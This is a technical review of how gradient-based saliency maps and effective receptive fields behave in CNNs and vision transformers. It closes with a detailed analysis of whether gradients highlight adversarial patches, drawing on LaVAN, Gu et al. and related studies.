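The results also depend on the choice of methods and networks. Daroya and her co-authors left out the plain gradient, which has the largest stability gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 of the methods compared above. They also trained the networks on the same kinds of flips and brightness changes used in the test, and some of the networks had first learned from unlabelled images. Transformers do better on average, but not in every comparison. For Grad-CAM++, ConvNeXt has a mean score of 63.4%, ahead of ViT-B/16 with 58.6%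 and Swin-T with 55.3%. ResNet-50 has only 42.9%, which entirely accounts for the weak CNN average. Daroya and her co-authors suggest that transformers do better because they can combine information from the whole image, but this explanation is incomplete, since ConvNeXt is a modern CNN and beats both transformers here.

### Randomisation checks

An older test is much less demanding than tests of localisation or faithfulness. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and his co-authors argued that a map can't help explain a network if it stays the same when the network's weights change. In their parameter-randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, cumulatively or in one layer at a time, and compared the new maps with the originals. In a second test, they compared maps from a normally trained network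 with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

A linear model's gradient is its weights, so it must change when they do. Some methods for deep networks turned out to depend far less on the weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation, which lets only positive gradients pass backwards through each ReLU, and its combination with Grad-CAM. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods passed fully. Zhang and Zhu report that the methods that passed were variants of the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, so they chose the plain gradient and SmoothGrad for their own study.

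Later work has cast doubt on the test. Adebayo and his co-authors compared maps using several similarity metrics, including rank correlation and SSIM. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* points out that some of these metrics showed a clear difference between maps that looked almost the same. Daroya and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict how a map should respond to randomised weights, so they used weights from earlier stages of real training instead.

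The most direct objection is that the images can confound the test. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well on this version, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

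The original check on CNNs showed that plain gradient maps depend on what the network has learned, which rules out one serious defect. A ViT's gradient also depends on its weights, so it would probably pass the check too. But passing would not explain why 44% of the map lies on the object in ResNet-50 and only 30% in ViT-B/16.

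## Averaging gradients to measure how far each network looks

The gradient maps compared so far start from a class score at the end of the network, but the backward pass can start from any unit inside it. Researchers use this to measure how far away a pixel can be and still affect that unit.

A unit's theoretical receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it at all. In a CNN, the size of the filters and how far they move at each step determine this region. In a ViT, it is the whole image from the first self-attention layer onward. The effective receptive field is the part of this region where changing a pixel noticeably changes the unit's output. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea for CNNs and measured the field with gradients.

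A common version averages the absolute gradient over N images:

R_p = (1/N) Σ_i |∂h(x_i)/∂x_p|

Here x_i is the i-th image, p is a pixel and h is the value of the chosen unit, usually one at the centre of a layer. A layer has many channels at its centre, so the result is usually an average over channels as well as images, which gives one picture per layer.

### The bell shape in convolutional networks

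In a CNN, many paths through the layers connect the unit to a pixel near the centre of its theoretical field, but very few connect it to a pixel at the edge. For example, with three layers of three-pixel-wide filters whose weights all equal one, the theoretical field along a single row is seven pixels wide. The gradients across it are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1, which are the numbers of paths from each pixel. In two dimensions, the row and column counts multiply, so the centre has 49 paths and each corner has one. About half of the total gradient lies in the middle 9 of the 49 pixels.

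Luo and his co-authors proved that with more layers this pattern approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve. For n layers with equal weights and filters of width k that move one pixel at a time, its standard deviation is

σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

A stack of n convolutional layers with k by k filters has a theoretical receptive field n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. With 3 by 3 filters, 20 layers have a theoretical width of 41 pixels and an effective field with a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels. With 80 layers, the theoretical width is 161 pixels and the standard deviation is 7.3. Quadrupling the depth makes the theoretical field about four times as wide but only doubles the effective one.

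The proof covers linear networks, and extending it to ReLUs requires independence assumptions that may not hold after training. In simulations, the effective field grew roughly as depth to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Luo and his co-authors also trained a ResNet to segment street scenes. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field was only about 100 pixels in diameter before training and 150 afterwards.

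The square-root rule doesn't hold across well-trained networks of different depths. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) fitted bell curves to the effective receptive fields of nine ResNet variants. The standard deviation was about 63 pixels for ResNet-50 and 60 for both ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, although the theoretical width rose from 427 to 1,451 pixels across the three.

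### ResNet and ViT, layer by layer

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) applied the measure to both architectures in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* They used 32 random ImageNet photographs and took the absolute gradient at the centre of each layer, averaged over channels. Their full set of figures covers ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16, where the number at the end of each ViT name is the width of an input patch in pixels. Unless they state otherwise, the networks were trained on JFT-300M, which contains about 300 million images.

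ResNet's receptive fields are small in the early layers and grow gradually. The ViT's early fields are larger than ResNet's, and about halfway through the network they spread across much more of the image. The paper gives no widths for these fields, so this comparison is based only on the pictures.

The attention weights support the same conclusion. For each head, Raghu et al. calculated the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. In the lowest layers, some heads had short average distances and others had long ones, while in the highest layers all the heads had long ones.

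Even in late layers, the ViT's receptive field has a bright square at the centre, which is the unit's own input patch. The residual connections cause this. A layer's output is y = x + f(x), so its gradient with respect to the pixels is the gradient of x plus the gradient of f(x). The x term carries the layer's input forward unchanged, and x started out as the embedding of that one patch.

To test this, the team also took the gradient of f(x) alone, before the addition. The central patch then no longer dominated in the later self-attention steps of ViT-B/32. It still dominated in the small network that follows each self-attention step, which makes sense because that network processes each vector separately. For ResNet-50, the receptive fields before and after the addition looked much the same. A late ViT layer can therefore look global or fairly local depending on whether the gradient is measured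 before or after the addition.

The centre of a layer also plays a different role in the two classifiers. ResNet averages all positions of its last layer before classifying, so its decision can depend on the whole image even if every unit has a narrow field. The standard ViT classifies from the class token alone, so the field of a patch vector in the last layer describes how the network processes patches but not what the decision depends on. The fields of patch vectors in earlier layers are more relevant, because the class token can still collect information from those vectors.

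How far a ViT looks depends partly on its training. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 on ImageNet alone, the attention heads in the early layers didn't learn to attend to nearby patches, although those of the smaller ViT-B/32 did. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* that a large trained ViT had a wider effective receptive field than smaller trained ones, while untrained ViTs of different sizes had indistinguishable fields.

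They also replaced the position embeddings of trained ViTs with random values. Patches next to the central one originally had more influence than distant patches, but after the change their influence was about the same. A CNN's preference for nearby pixels is built into its filters, whereas a ViT has to learn it through the position embeddings.

### What averaging keeps and what it removes

A gradient map of one photograph reflects both the network and the photograph. Kim and colleagues average gradients over many images because, they say, the gradient from a single image is sparse and depends on that image. If the images are unrelated, averaging N gradient maps shrinks the random part of the result by a factor of √N, or about 5.7 for 32 images.

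However, this averaging takes absolute values first, so opposite signs can't cancel and noise isn't removed as it is in SmoothGrad. If a distant pixel has a gradient of +0.1 in half the images and −0.1 in the other half, its signed average is zero but its value in the field is 0.1. A network with noisy gradients can therefore appear to have a wide reach even if distant pixels have no consistent effect. This could exaggerate the ViT's reach somewhat, because its individual maps are noisier than ResNet's.

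Averaging can also reveal regular patterns that are hard to see in a single map. In the 2021 study, Kim and colleagues found a checkerboard in the field of a ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet. It arises when a filter with an odd width moves two pixels at a time. A filter three pixels wide, for example, covers pixels alternately once and twice, and the imbalance builds up over the layers. The same pattern appeared when they computed gradients from the network's final output, so some of the fine texture in a CNN's gradient maps comes from the architecture, not the photograph.

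Averaging gradients over many images hides how a unit responds to each one. If a unit is sensitive to the left side in half the photographs and to the right side in the other half, its average field is symmetrical, although no single photograph produces a symmetrical map. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) criticises the measure because it doesn't identify the pixels that activate a feature in a given image. The paper instead proposes an instance-specific field, which scores each pixel of an image by its contribution to one feature.

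The receptive field also doesn't measure how pixels affect the class score, because the calculation starts from an internal unit and later layers may ignore part of what that unit responds to. Nor does it show how a network responds to a perturbation such as an adversarial patch. It averages the effects of very small changes to ordinary photographs, while a patch changes its pixels a great deal and may also change the attention weights. Two networks with identical receptive fields could therefore respond very differently to the same patch.

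### Measurements on newer networks

Recent papers often use this measure to compare a new design with older ones. *MFil-Mamba* (2026) finds that ResNet-50 has a very local receptive field, while the field of DeiT-S covers the whole image but is strongest at the centre. *VisionHOPE* (2026) also finds that the field is local for ResNet-50 and concentrated around the centre for DeiT-S. Both papers include state space models, which process the patches as a sequence. Some of these models have fields with crosses or stripes along the scan direction.

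The results for Swin are less consistent. *MFil-Mamba* describes Swin's receptive field as local because its self-attention works inside windows. But in the 2023 study, Kim and colleagues found a wider field for Swin than for the plain ViT. *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (2022) found that the field of a Swin-type network leans towards the bottom right, the direction its windows shift.

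Differences in method may explain some of this disagreement. *VisionHOPE* starts from the four central positions after the network's second processing block, keeps only positive gradients and averages over 50,000 images. Kim and colleagues also keep only positive gradients, but they start from the last layer. *SF-Mamba* (2026) squares the gradients, which makes every bell-shaped field look narrower, so a standard deviation of 60 pixels would measure as about 42.

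Numbers are easier to compare than saliency maps. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026), which studies one-dimensional data instead of images, reports the fraction of a model's sensitivity that lies within a fixed distance of a given point. Like the gradient share, this fraction doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradients. The paper introduces it because a model that can use distant information may not use it.

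### Whether a wide field predicts behaviour

A CNN can have a wide receptive field without self-attention. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) introduced RepLKNet, a CNN with filters up to 31 positions wide, and used 50 images to measure how much of the image a central rectangle must cover to contain a given share of the total contribution.

| Network | Area containing 50% of the total | Area containing 99% of the total |
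|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| RepLKNet-13 | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet-31 | 43.2% | 98.6% |

A perfectly even field would need 50% of the area to contain 50% of the total, so RepLKNet-31 is not far from even. Yet the wider field of RepLKNet-31 came with only a small rise in ImageNet accuracy, from 83.02% for RepLKNet-13 to 83.07%. The score for scene segmentation, where an object's surroundings matter more, rose from 48.35 to 49.17. The larger filters also add parameters, so the wider field may not account for the whole gain.

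Among the nine ResNet variants that Kim and colleagues measured in 2021, a wider field was not associated with higher accuracy either. ResNet-34 had the widest field, with a standard deviation of about 97 pixels, but was only 73.3% accurate. Wide-ResNet-101-2 had one of the narrowest, at about 58 pixels, and reached 78.8%. The rank correlation between field width and accuracy, calculated from the printed values, is about −0.4, which isn't clearly different from zero with so few networks.

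*Demystify Transformers & Convolutions* offers a better-controlled test because it puts different kinds of self-attention and convolution into the same overall design. It found no strong correlation between field size and object-detection accuracy. The geometry of the connections mattered more. Moving each self-attention window off centre without changing its size lowered ImageNet accuracy from 84.0% to 82.7%. *UniConvNet* (2025) likewise argues that a smooth, bell-shaped decline from the centre matters more than width, though its evidence comes largely from comparing networks that also differ in other ways.

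Restricting how far self-attention reaches can even improve a transformer. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) trained ViTs on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, and limited self-attention to neighbourhoods of different sizes. A neighbourhood of 5 by 5 positions gave lower error than the full 8 by 8 grid. They conclude that self-attention helps because its weights depend on the image, not because it connects distant regions. However, they limited the reach of each layer, and information can still cross the grid over several layers, so the experiment doesn't show that a narrow effective receptive field is better.

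*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested how well 86 networks recognise objects by the arrangement of their parts. Disabling parts of the self-attention indicated that this ability depends on long-range interactions in the intermediate layers. ImageNet accuracy did not fully explain which networks were good at it.

The evidence on robustness is more indirect. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) tested large-filter CNNs, ordinary CNNs and ViTs on six ImageNet-based datasets, and found the large-filter CNNs about as robust as ViTs or more so. Self-attention is therefore not necessary for this kind of robustness. A wide receptive field might contribute to it, but comparing finished networks can't separate the field's effect from that of their other differences.

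## The 2018 finding that a convolutional network's gradients overlook an adversarial patch

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a classifier mislabel the image. The rest of the image stays the same, so the patch must have caused any change in the prediction. Patched images are therefore a useful test of whether a saliency map locates the cause of an error.

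Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made patches that work on many different photographs. In one demonstration, the CNN VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker of the patch on the table, it returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. They suggested that because a photograph may show several things but has only one correct label in image classification, a network has to learn to detect the most "salient" item, and that the patch exploits this by being "much more salient than objects in the real world". They presented this explanation as a belief and did not measure salience. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster fooled the networks far less often, which shows that the patch is more effective but doesn't explain why.

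In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) used gradients to test the explanation and found that the most active part of the gradient map was hardly ever at the patch.

### The patches

The network was Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet. Its input was 299 by 299 pixels and the patch was 42 by 42, so the patch covered about 2% of the image. Brown and colleagues' patches had to cover about 10% of the image to work in 90% of cases, and Karmon and colleagues did not run their gradient test on those patches.

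At each training step, they pasted the patch at a random position in one of 100 photographs, then adjusted the patch's pixels to raise the logit of a chosen target class and lower that of the photograph's original class. They stopped once the target class had a probability of at least 0.9 for 30 consecutive steps. They made two patches for each of 14 target classes. One patch's pixels could take any value, while the other's had to stay within the valid range for images.

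For the gradient test, the researchers pasted all 28 patches into the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs, because a patch there is unlikely to cover the main object. The unrestricted patches always displaced the original class and put the target class first in 89% of cases. Patches restricted to valid pixel values displaced the original class in 78.9% of cases and put the target class first in 74.1%.

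### The gradient-fix map

Instead of computing one gradient, Karmon and colleagues tried to repair each patched image. They changed the whole image in small gradient steps towards its original class until the network returned that class again. The gradient-fix map adds up the absolute size of these steps at every pixel:

G = Σ_t |x_(t+1) − x_t|

Here x_0 is the patched image and x_t is the image after t steps. In a second version, the steps move away from the target class instead of towards the original class.

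If one step is enough, the map is an ordinary gradient map up to a constant factor. With more steps, each gradient comes from a slightly different image, so the map also reflects how the network's sensitivity changes as the image changes. The map adds up the sizes of the steps regardless of direction, so a pixel that moves by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.2 gets a value of 0.5, although it ends up only 0.3 from where it started.

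What the map shows also depends on the class. A map of steps towards "killer whale" shows where a change would most easily strengthen the evidence for a killer whale, and much of that area is naturally on the whale. It doesn't directly show why the network returned "baseball". The steps away from the target class come closer to showing that, and the first of them uses the gradient of the class the network currently predicts.

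In the killer whale example, the steps towards the original class changed the patch a lot but also changed the whale's body. The steps away from "baseball" were smaller overall, with at least as much activity outside the patch as inside it. In another example, a patch made the network classify a sports car as an iPod with 98% confidence. Both versions of the map showed almost no activity in the patch, and the steps towards "sports car" strengthened the car's front.

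### The MAX and SUM scores

To measure this on all the images, Karmon and colleagues gave two scores to each 42 by 42 window of a gradient-fix map:

- MAX is the largest absolute value in the window.
- SUM is the sum of the absolute values in the window.

For each score, they took the window with the highest value and checked whether it overlapped the patch at all. Each row of the table covers 1,400 combinations of a photograph and a target class.

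| Pixel values in the patch | Direction of the steps | Overlap by MAX | Overlap by SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Towards the original class | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Unrestricted | Away from the target class | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Valid | Towards the original class | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Valid | Away from the target class | 0.7% | 5.2% |

The lowest figures correspond to about two images out of 1,400, and the highest to about 75.

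With valid pixel values, the network still returned the original class for about 21% of the images, so those images needed no repair. Karmon and colleagues don't explain how they counted them. If they counted them all as having no overlap, the 5.4% would rise to 6.8% among the images that needed repair, still a small minority.

Both scores depend only on the window with the most gradient. Suppose the window over the patch contains 9% of a map's total and the best window on the object contains 10%. The patch then has more than four times the gradient share expected from its area, but the image counts as a miss. A low overlap rate therefore doesn't mean the patch has little gradient. Gu and colleagues later applied altered versions of both scores to DeiT and ResNet.

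### Comparing the scores with chance

The patch covers 2% of the image, but the chance rate is slightly higher because any overlap counts. A 42 by 42 window has 258 × 258 possible positions, and 42 × 42 of them, or 2.7%, overlap a patch in the corner. For a patch in the centre, the figure would be about 10%.

All the MAX rates are well below the chance rate of 2.7%, and so are the SUM rates for patches with unrestricted values. For patches with valid pixel values, which are more realistic, the SUM rates are about twice the chance rate, but the most active window still overlapped the patch in only about one image in 19.

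Even 2.7% is probably too high a standard for a corner, because a CNN doesn't treat all positions equally. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) counted how often each pixel takes part in a convolution. With a 3 by 3 filter and no padding, a corner pixel takes part in only one operation instead of the usual nine. Adding a border of zeros one pixel wide raises the corner's count to four, and the differences between pixels grow from layer to layer. The inner part of a 42-pixel patch should be less affected because it is further from the edge. Alsallakh and colleagues also note that the objects in ImageNet photographs are mostly away from the edges, so training does little to make a network sensitive to the corners.

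A better comparison would be the same corner of the original photograph, or that corner with an ordinary picture pasted into it, but Karmon and colleagues report neither. If the most active window overlapped that corner in only 0.1% of unaltered photographs, a rate of 5.4% would mean that the patch had made the corner far more salient. If the rate was already 5%, the patch would have made almost no difference.

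The gradient measurements come from one corner only, so it is also unclear whether the result holds for other positions. The patches themselves, with unrestricted values, stopped the network from returning the original class at 97% of the positions tested. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) pasted ten patches at every second pixel position in 50,000 photographs and found stable hot-spots where networks were especially vulnerable, so a single fixed position can be unrepresentative.

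### Replacing a patch and changing it slightly

Karmon and colleagues concluded that the network does not seem to "see" that it is being fooled. They usually qualified this with a phrase like "at least according to its gradients", but later accounts have been less careful. For example, the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) states that the claim by Brown and colleagues "was invalidated".

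The gradients don't justify such a strong conclusion. Whenever a patch changes the prediction, putting the original pixels back restores the original class, so replacing the region has a large effect. The gradient inside the patch can still be small because it is what Ancona and colleagues call a local attribution, which reflects only the effect of slight changes to the pixels.

Optimisation can even produce this combination, as a hypothetical example (not a result from *LaVAN*) shows. Suppose the target class's score depends on a single patch pixel x through s(x) = 1 − (1 − x)², and x starts at 0. The slope is 2(1 − x), and at each step the attacker increases x by a quarter of the slope.

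| Steps taken | x | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.06 |

After five steps, setting the pixel back to 0 would lower the score by 0.999, but the slope at its current value is only 0.06 because the attacker has followed the gradient to a point where the score is nearly flat. A background pixel y that contributes 0.5y to the score always has a slope of 0.5. It would be eight times as bright as the patch pixel in a gradient map, even though the attacker never changed it and it played no part in the misclassification.

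A gradient-fix map reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the score has to fall by 0.3 for the original class to return, and that moving both pixels downhill by the same rule achieves this in five steps. The slope at x grows as the patch pixel leaves the flat region, and that pixel's steps add up to 0.21, compared with 0.63 for the background pixel. The background pixel is now three times as bright as the patch pixel instead of eight times, because the repair ends before the patch pixel's total can reach the background pixel's.

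*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that every purely local method is vulnerable to flat regions of this kind, and recommends averaging gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does. With the original photograph as the baseline, Integrated Gradients would assign zero to every pixel outside the patch, because those pixels are the same in both images. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that the values add up to the total change in the score, so the patch would get all of it. This is true of any patch and any differentiable network, so we would learn nothing about Inception v3 in particular. But it does show that the answer depends heavily on whether we ask about replacing the original pixels with the patch or about changing pixels slightly.

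Flat regions may not explain the *LaVAN* result. Training stopped at a probability of about 0.9, possibly before the gradient had become very small. A transferable patch also has to work on many photographs, so its gradient may be close to zero on average but large for a particular photograph. On the new photographs, only 43% of the unrestricted patches and 28.3% of the valid ones gave the target class a probability of 0.9 or more.

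Restricting pixels to valid values could also matter. A pixel at maximum brightness can still have a large gradient, because the score might rise steeply if the pixel could get brighter. An unrestricted pixel can keep changing until its gradient is near zero. This would fit the difference in the SUM rates, about 5% compared with 0.14%, but the MAX rates hardly differ between the two kinds of patch. Tracking the gradient inside the patch during training would directly test the explanation.

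### Other maps of patched images

Two other studies show that saliency maps can highlight adversarial patches on CNNs. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, re-implemented the LaVAN attack and found that the saliency maps generally had very dense clusters around the patch. His defence finds these clusters and covers them before the network classifies the image again. On VGG-19, it undid 98% of the targeted attacks with patches covering 2% of the image and a target probability of 0.9. It also made the network misclassify 12% of clean images, so it sometimes covered parts the network needed to classify them.

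Hayes used guided backpropagation, which depends less on the network's weights than the plain gradient does. He also tested this defence on a different network and made a separate patch for each image, so his results don't directly contradict those of Karmon and colleagues. But they count against a simple version of the flat-region explanation, in which stronger attacks always leave weaker gradients. If that were true, the defence should have worked best against weak attacks, but it undid only 63% of the attacks that stopped as soon as the network made any mistake. Hayes attributes this to their weaker gradient signals.

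Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, applied Grad-CAM to a version of VGG-19, using a larger patch that covered 8.2% of the image. Although the patch was in the top left corner, it contained 76% of the map's total for the target class. A patch in a corner can therefore dominate at least one kind of map.

They then trained patches to change the prediction while keeping the Grad-CAM map dark over the patch. The share of the map inside the patch fell to 6.8%, less than the patch's share of the image area, while the attack still produced the target class in 78% of cases, down from almost 100%. The patch caused the error both times, so a region that is dark in a saliency map may still be the cause of an error.

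## Gradient maps of DeiT and ResNet under adversarial patches

*LaVAN* tested only one CNN, so it left open whether a transformer's gradients also fail to highlight an adversarial patch. Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on two pairs of networks, each a DeiT and a ResNet, and presented the results at the 2022 European Conference on Computer Vision. Like Karmon and colleagues, they used gradients, which are available for both architectures. They concluded that an adversarial patch attracts a DeiT's attention but hardly attracts a ResNet's.

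### Matching the networks

Training can change how easily an attack fools a network and what its gradient maps look like. To test how much training can matter, Gu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with and without two common techniques. Weight standardisation rescales each filter's weights to the same mean and spread, and group normalisation does something similar to the activations within groups of channels.

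Their supplement, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, reports that the two techniques together left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged (93.4% without them, 93.8% with them) but raised the fooling rate of a one-patch attack from 35.9% to 71.1%. The fooling rate is the percentage of images the network classified correctly before the attack but misclassifies after it. This 35-point increase within one basic architecture is larger than the 31-point gap the team later found between DeiT-small and ResNet50.

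They therefore trained all four of their main networks themselves, on ImageNet alone, with the recipe developed for DeiT. They left out the recipe's optional distillation, in which a network also learns from another network's outputs.

| Pair | Network | Parameters | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | ResNet50 | 25 million | 78.79% |
| Larger | DeiT-small | 22 million | 79.85% |
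| Smaller | ResNet18 | 12 million | 69.39% |
| Smaller | DeiT-tiny | 5 million | 72.18% |

The larger pair is the better match. In the smaller pair, DeiT-tiny has less than half as many parameters as ResNet18 and is almost three points more accurate. The shared training recipe could also favour DeiT, since DeiT's designers tuned the recipe for that architecture. Still, this comparison is much fairer than the 2026 benchmark of eight networks, which used existing models unchanged.

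### Fooling rates

The attack overwrites one of the 196 input patches with random noise, then changes the noise over 10,000 steps to increase the training loss for the true class, which makes that class less probable. Each step moves a pixel by 2/255 of the brightness range, and pixels may take any valid value. The attack optimizes each patch for one network, one photograph and one position, whereas Karmon and colleagues trained each patch to work on many photographs. The patch is also smaller than theirs, covering 0.5% of the image instead of 2%.

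| Adversarial patches | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |

Each rate is an average over 19,600 attacked images that both networks in the pair had classified correctly before the attack. The number is probably 100 photographs times 196 positions, because the supplement lists a fooling rate for every position, and those rates average 30.6% for ResNet50 and 61.5% for DeiT-small. Attacks on the same photograph are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 19,600. Even with only 100 independent attacks per network, though, a gap of 31 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

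The gap depends heavily on where the patch is. The fooling rate averages 15% for ResNet50 and 66% for DeiT-small over the four corner positions, and 42% and 73% over the four central ones. To check whether this was because ImageNet photographs usually have their main object near the middle, the team also attacked ResNet18 on photographs with the object in a corner. The centre was still the weakest area, and they attributed the pattern to the architecture, suggesting that central pixels affect more of a ResNet's units.

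On ordinary photographs, ResNet18's fooling rate is about 19% with the patch in the corners and 56% with it in the centre. On photographs with objects in the corners, the rates are about 40% and 56%. The gap between centre and corner is less than half as large when the objects are in the corners, so the position of the object seems to matter as well.

DeiT was also easier to fool under other versions of the attack. When the patch had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, the fooling rates were 7.4% for ResNet50 and 24.9% for DeiT-small. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255, which is too little for people to notice, the rates were 2.9% and 4.1%. That gap is small, but the rates for the smaller pair of models were further apart, at 3.1% for the ResNet and 11.2% for the DeiT.

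In the main attack on DeiT, the adversarial patch is aligned exactly with one input patch, which helps the attacker by giving them control of everything in that patch's embedding. When the team instead placed the patch at random, so that it could straddle several input patches, DeiT-small's fooling rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. The team reports that DeiT remained more vulnerable than ResNet. If ResNet50's rate stayed near 30.6%, alignment accounts for a little under half of the original gap between the two models. The gradient measurements below are for aligned patches.

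### What the gradient maps look like

Gu and colleagues marked the position of the adversarial patch on each map with a blue box. For ResNet50, the map of the attacked image looks much like that of the clean image. For DeiT-small, most of the bright area is still on the object, but some of it has moved to the patch.

They then scored the maps with altered versions of Karmon and colleagues' two measures. In these versions, SUM is the patch's share of the gradient, and MAX is the percentage of cases in which the map's largest value lies inside the patch. They computed both measures for the gradient of the true class and for the gradient of the class the network wrongly predicted. They also repeated the measurement with adversarial patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which cover four input patches.

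If a map were equally bright everywhere, a 16-pixel patch would contain 1/196 (0.51%) of the total brightness, and a 32-pixel patch would contain 4/196 (2.04%). The table gives the gradient shares as percentages, with their ratios to these even shares in brackets.

| Network | True class, 16 pixels | True class, 32 pixels | Wrong class, 16 pixels | Wrong class, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even map | 0.51 | 2.04 | 0.51 | 2.04 |
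| ResNet50 | 0.42 (0.8) | 1.40 (0.7) | 0.55 (1.1) | 2.08 (1.0) |
| DeiT-small | 1.98 (3.9) | 5.33 (2.6) | 2.21 (4.3) | 6.31 (3.1) |
| ResNet18 | 0.24 (0.5) | 0.74 (0.4) | 0.38 (0.7) | 1.31 (0.6) |
| DeiT-tiny | 1.04 (2.0) | 3.97 (1.9) | 1.33 (2.6) | 4.97 (2.4) |

The MAX scores, also in per cent, differ far more between the architectures. The first row is the rate expected if the largest value were equally likely to be at any pixel.

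| Network | True class, 16 pixels | True class, 32 pixels | Wrong class, 16 pixels | Wrong class, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.51 | 2.04 | 0.51 | 2.04 |
| ResNet50 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| DeiT-small | 8.3 | 8.39 | 9.63 | 12.53 |
| ResNet18 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| DeiT-tiny | 3.67 | 5.90 | 6.49 | 10.16 |

In every column, each DeiT has 3 to 5.4 times the gradient share of its paired ResNet. The choice of class matters less, but the share is always higher for the wrong class, which makes sense because the patch produced the evidence for that class. For the wrong class, ResNet50's patch has about as much gradient as an average part of the image, so it would be an exaggeration to say that ResNet50's gradients miss the patch.

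Within an architecture, a higher gradient share also doesn't correspond to greater vulnerability. Patches have a higher share in ResNet50 than in ResNet18, and in DeiT-small than in DeiT-tiny, but in both pairs a single patch fools the network with the higher share less often. This may mean little with only two networks per architecture, but it is a reason not to use the gradient share to measure how easy a network is to fool.

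### Does the patch attract attention?

A DeiT's patch gets several times its proportional share of the gradient but doesn't dominate the map, so "attracting attention" is a strong description. Even on DeiT-small, about 98% of the gradient lies outside a 16-pixel patch and about 94% outside a 32-pixel one. The brightest pixel is outside the patch in at least seven cases out of eight.

The word "attracting" also implies a change, and the table has no values for the same positions in the clean images. In principle, those positions could have been just as bright before the attack. It turns out that simple arithmetic can supply much of the missing comparison. The 196 input patches cover the image exactly once, so their gradient shares in any clean map add up to 100% and average 0.51%, however unevenly the gradient is spread. The largest value also lies in exactly one of the 196. If the table averages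 over all positions in each photograph, 0.51% is therefore the exact clean value for both SUM and MAX, for any network and any class. (The same reasoning gives 2.04% for the larger patches, provided that their positions didn't overlap.)

On this reading, the attack raises the patched region's share almost fourfold on DeiT-small, but lowers it by almost a fifth on ResNet50 and by about half on ResNet18. The region's chance of containing the largest value falls to a third of its clean value on ResNet50 and to about a fiftieth on ResNet18. For the true class, the patch therefore darkens its part of a ResNet's map. *LaVAN* could not establish this because it measured gradients for only one corner.

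### Failed attacks

It isn't clear whether the table covers all positions. Gu and colleagues describe its entries as averages over all patches, which suggests they included failed attacks. But a failed attack produces no wrong class, so at least the columns for the wrong class may contain only successes. This could distort the comparison, since 69% of the one-patch attacks on ResNet50 fail, compared with 38% on DeiT-small.

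Suppose first that the table includes failed attacks. Failed patches might have less gradient than successful ones, which would lower ResNet50's average more than DeiT-small's because more attacks on ResNet50 failed. Assume that successful patches have the same share s on both networks and that failed patches have no gradient, the most extreme case. The averages would then be 0.615s for DeiT-small and 0.306s for ResNet50, a ratio of 2.0, but the actual ratio for the true class is 4.7. In the smaller pair, failures could produce a ratio of at most 1.6, and the actual ratio is 4.3. Failed attacks could therefore explain only part of the gap.

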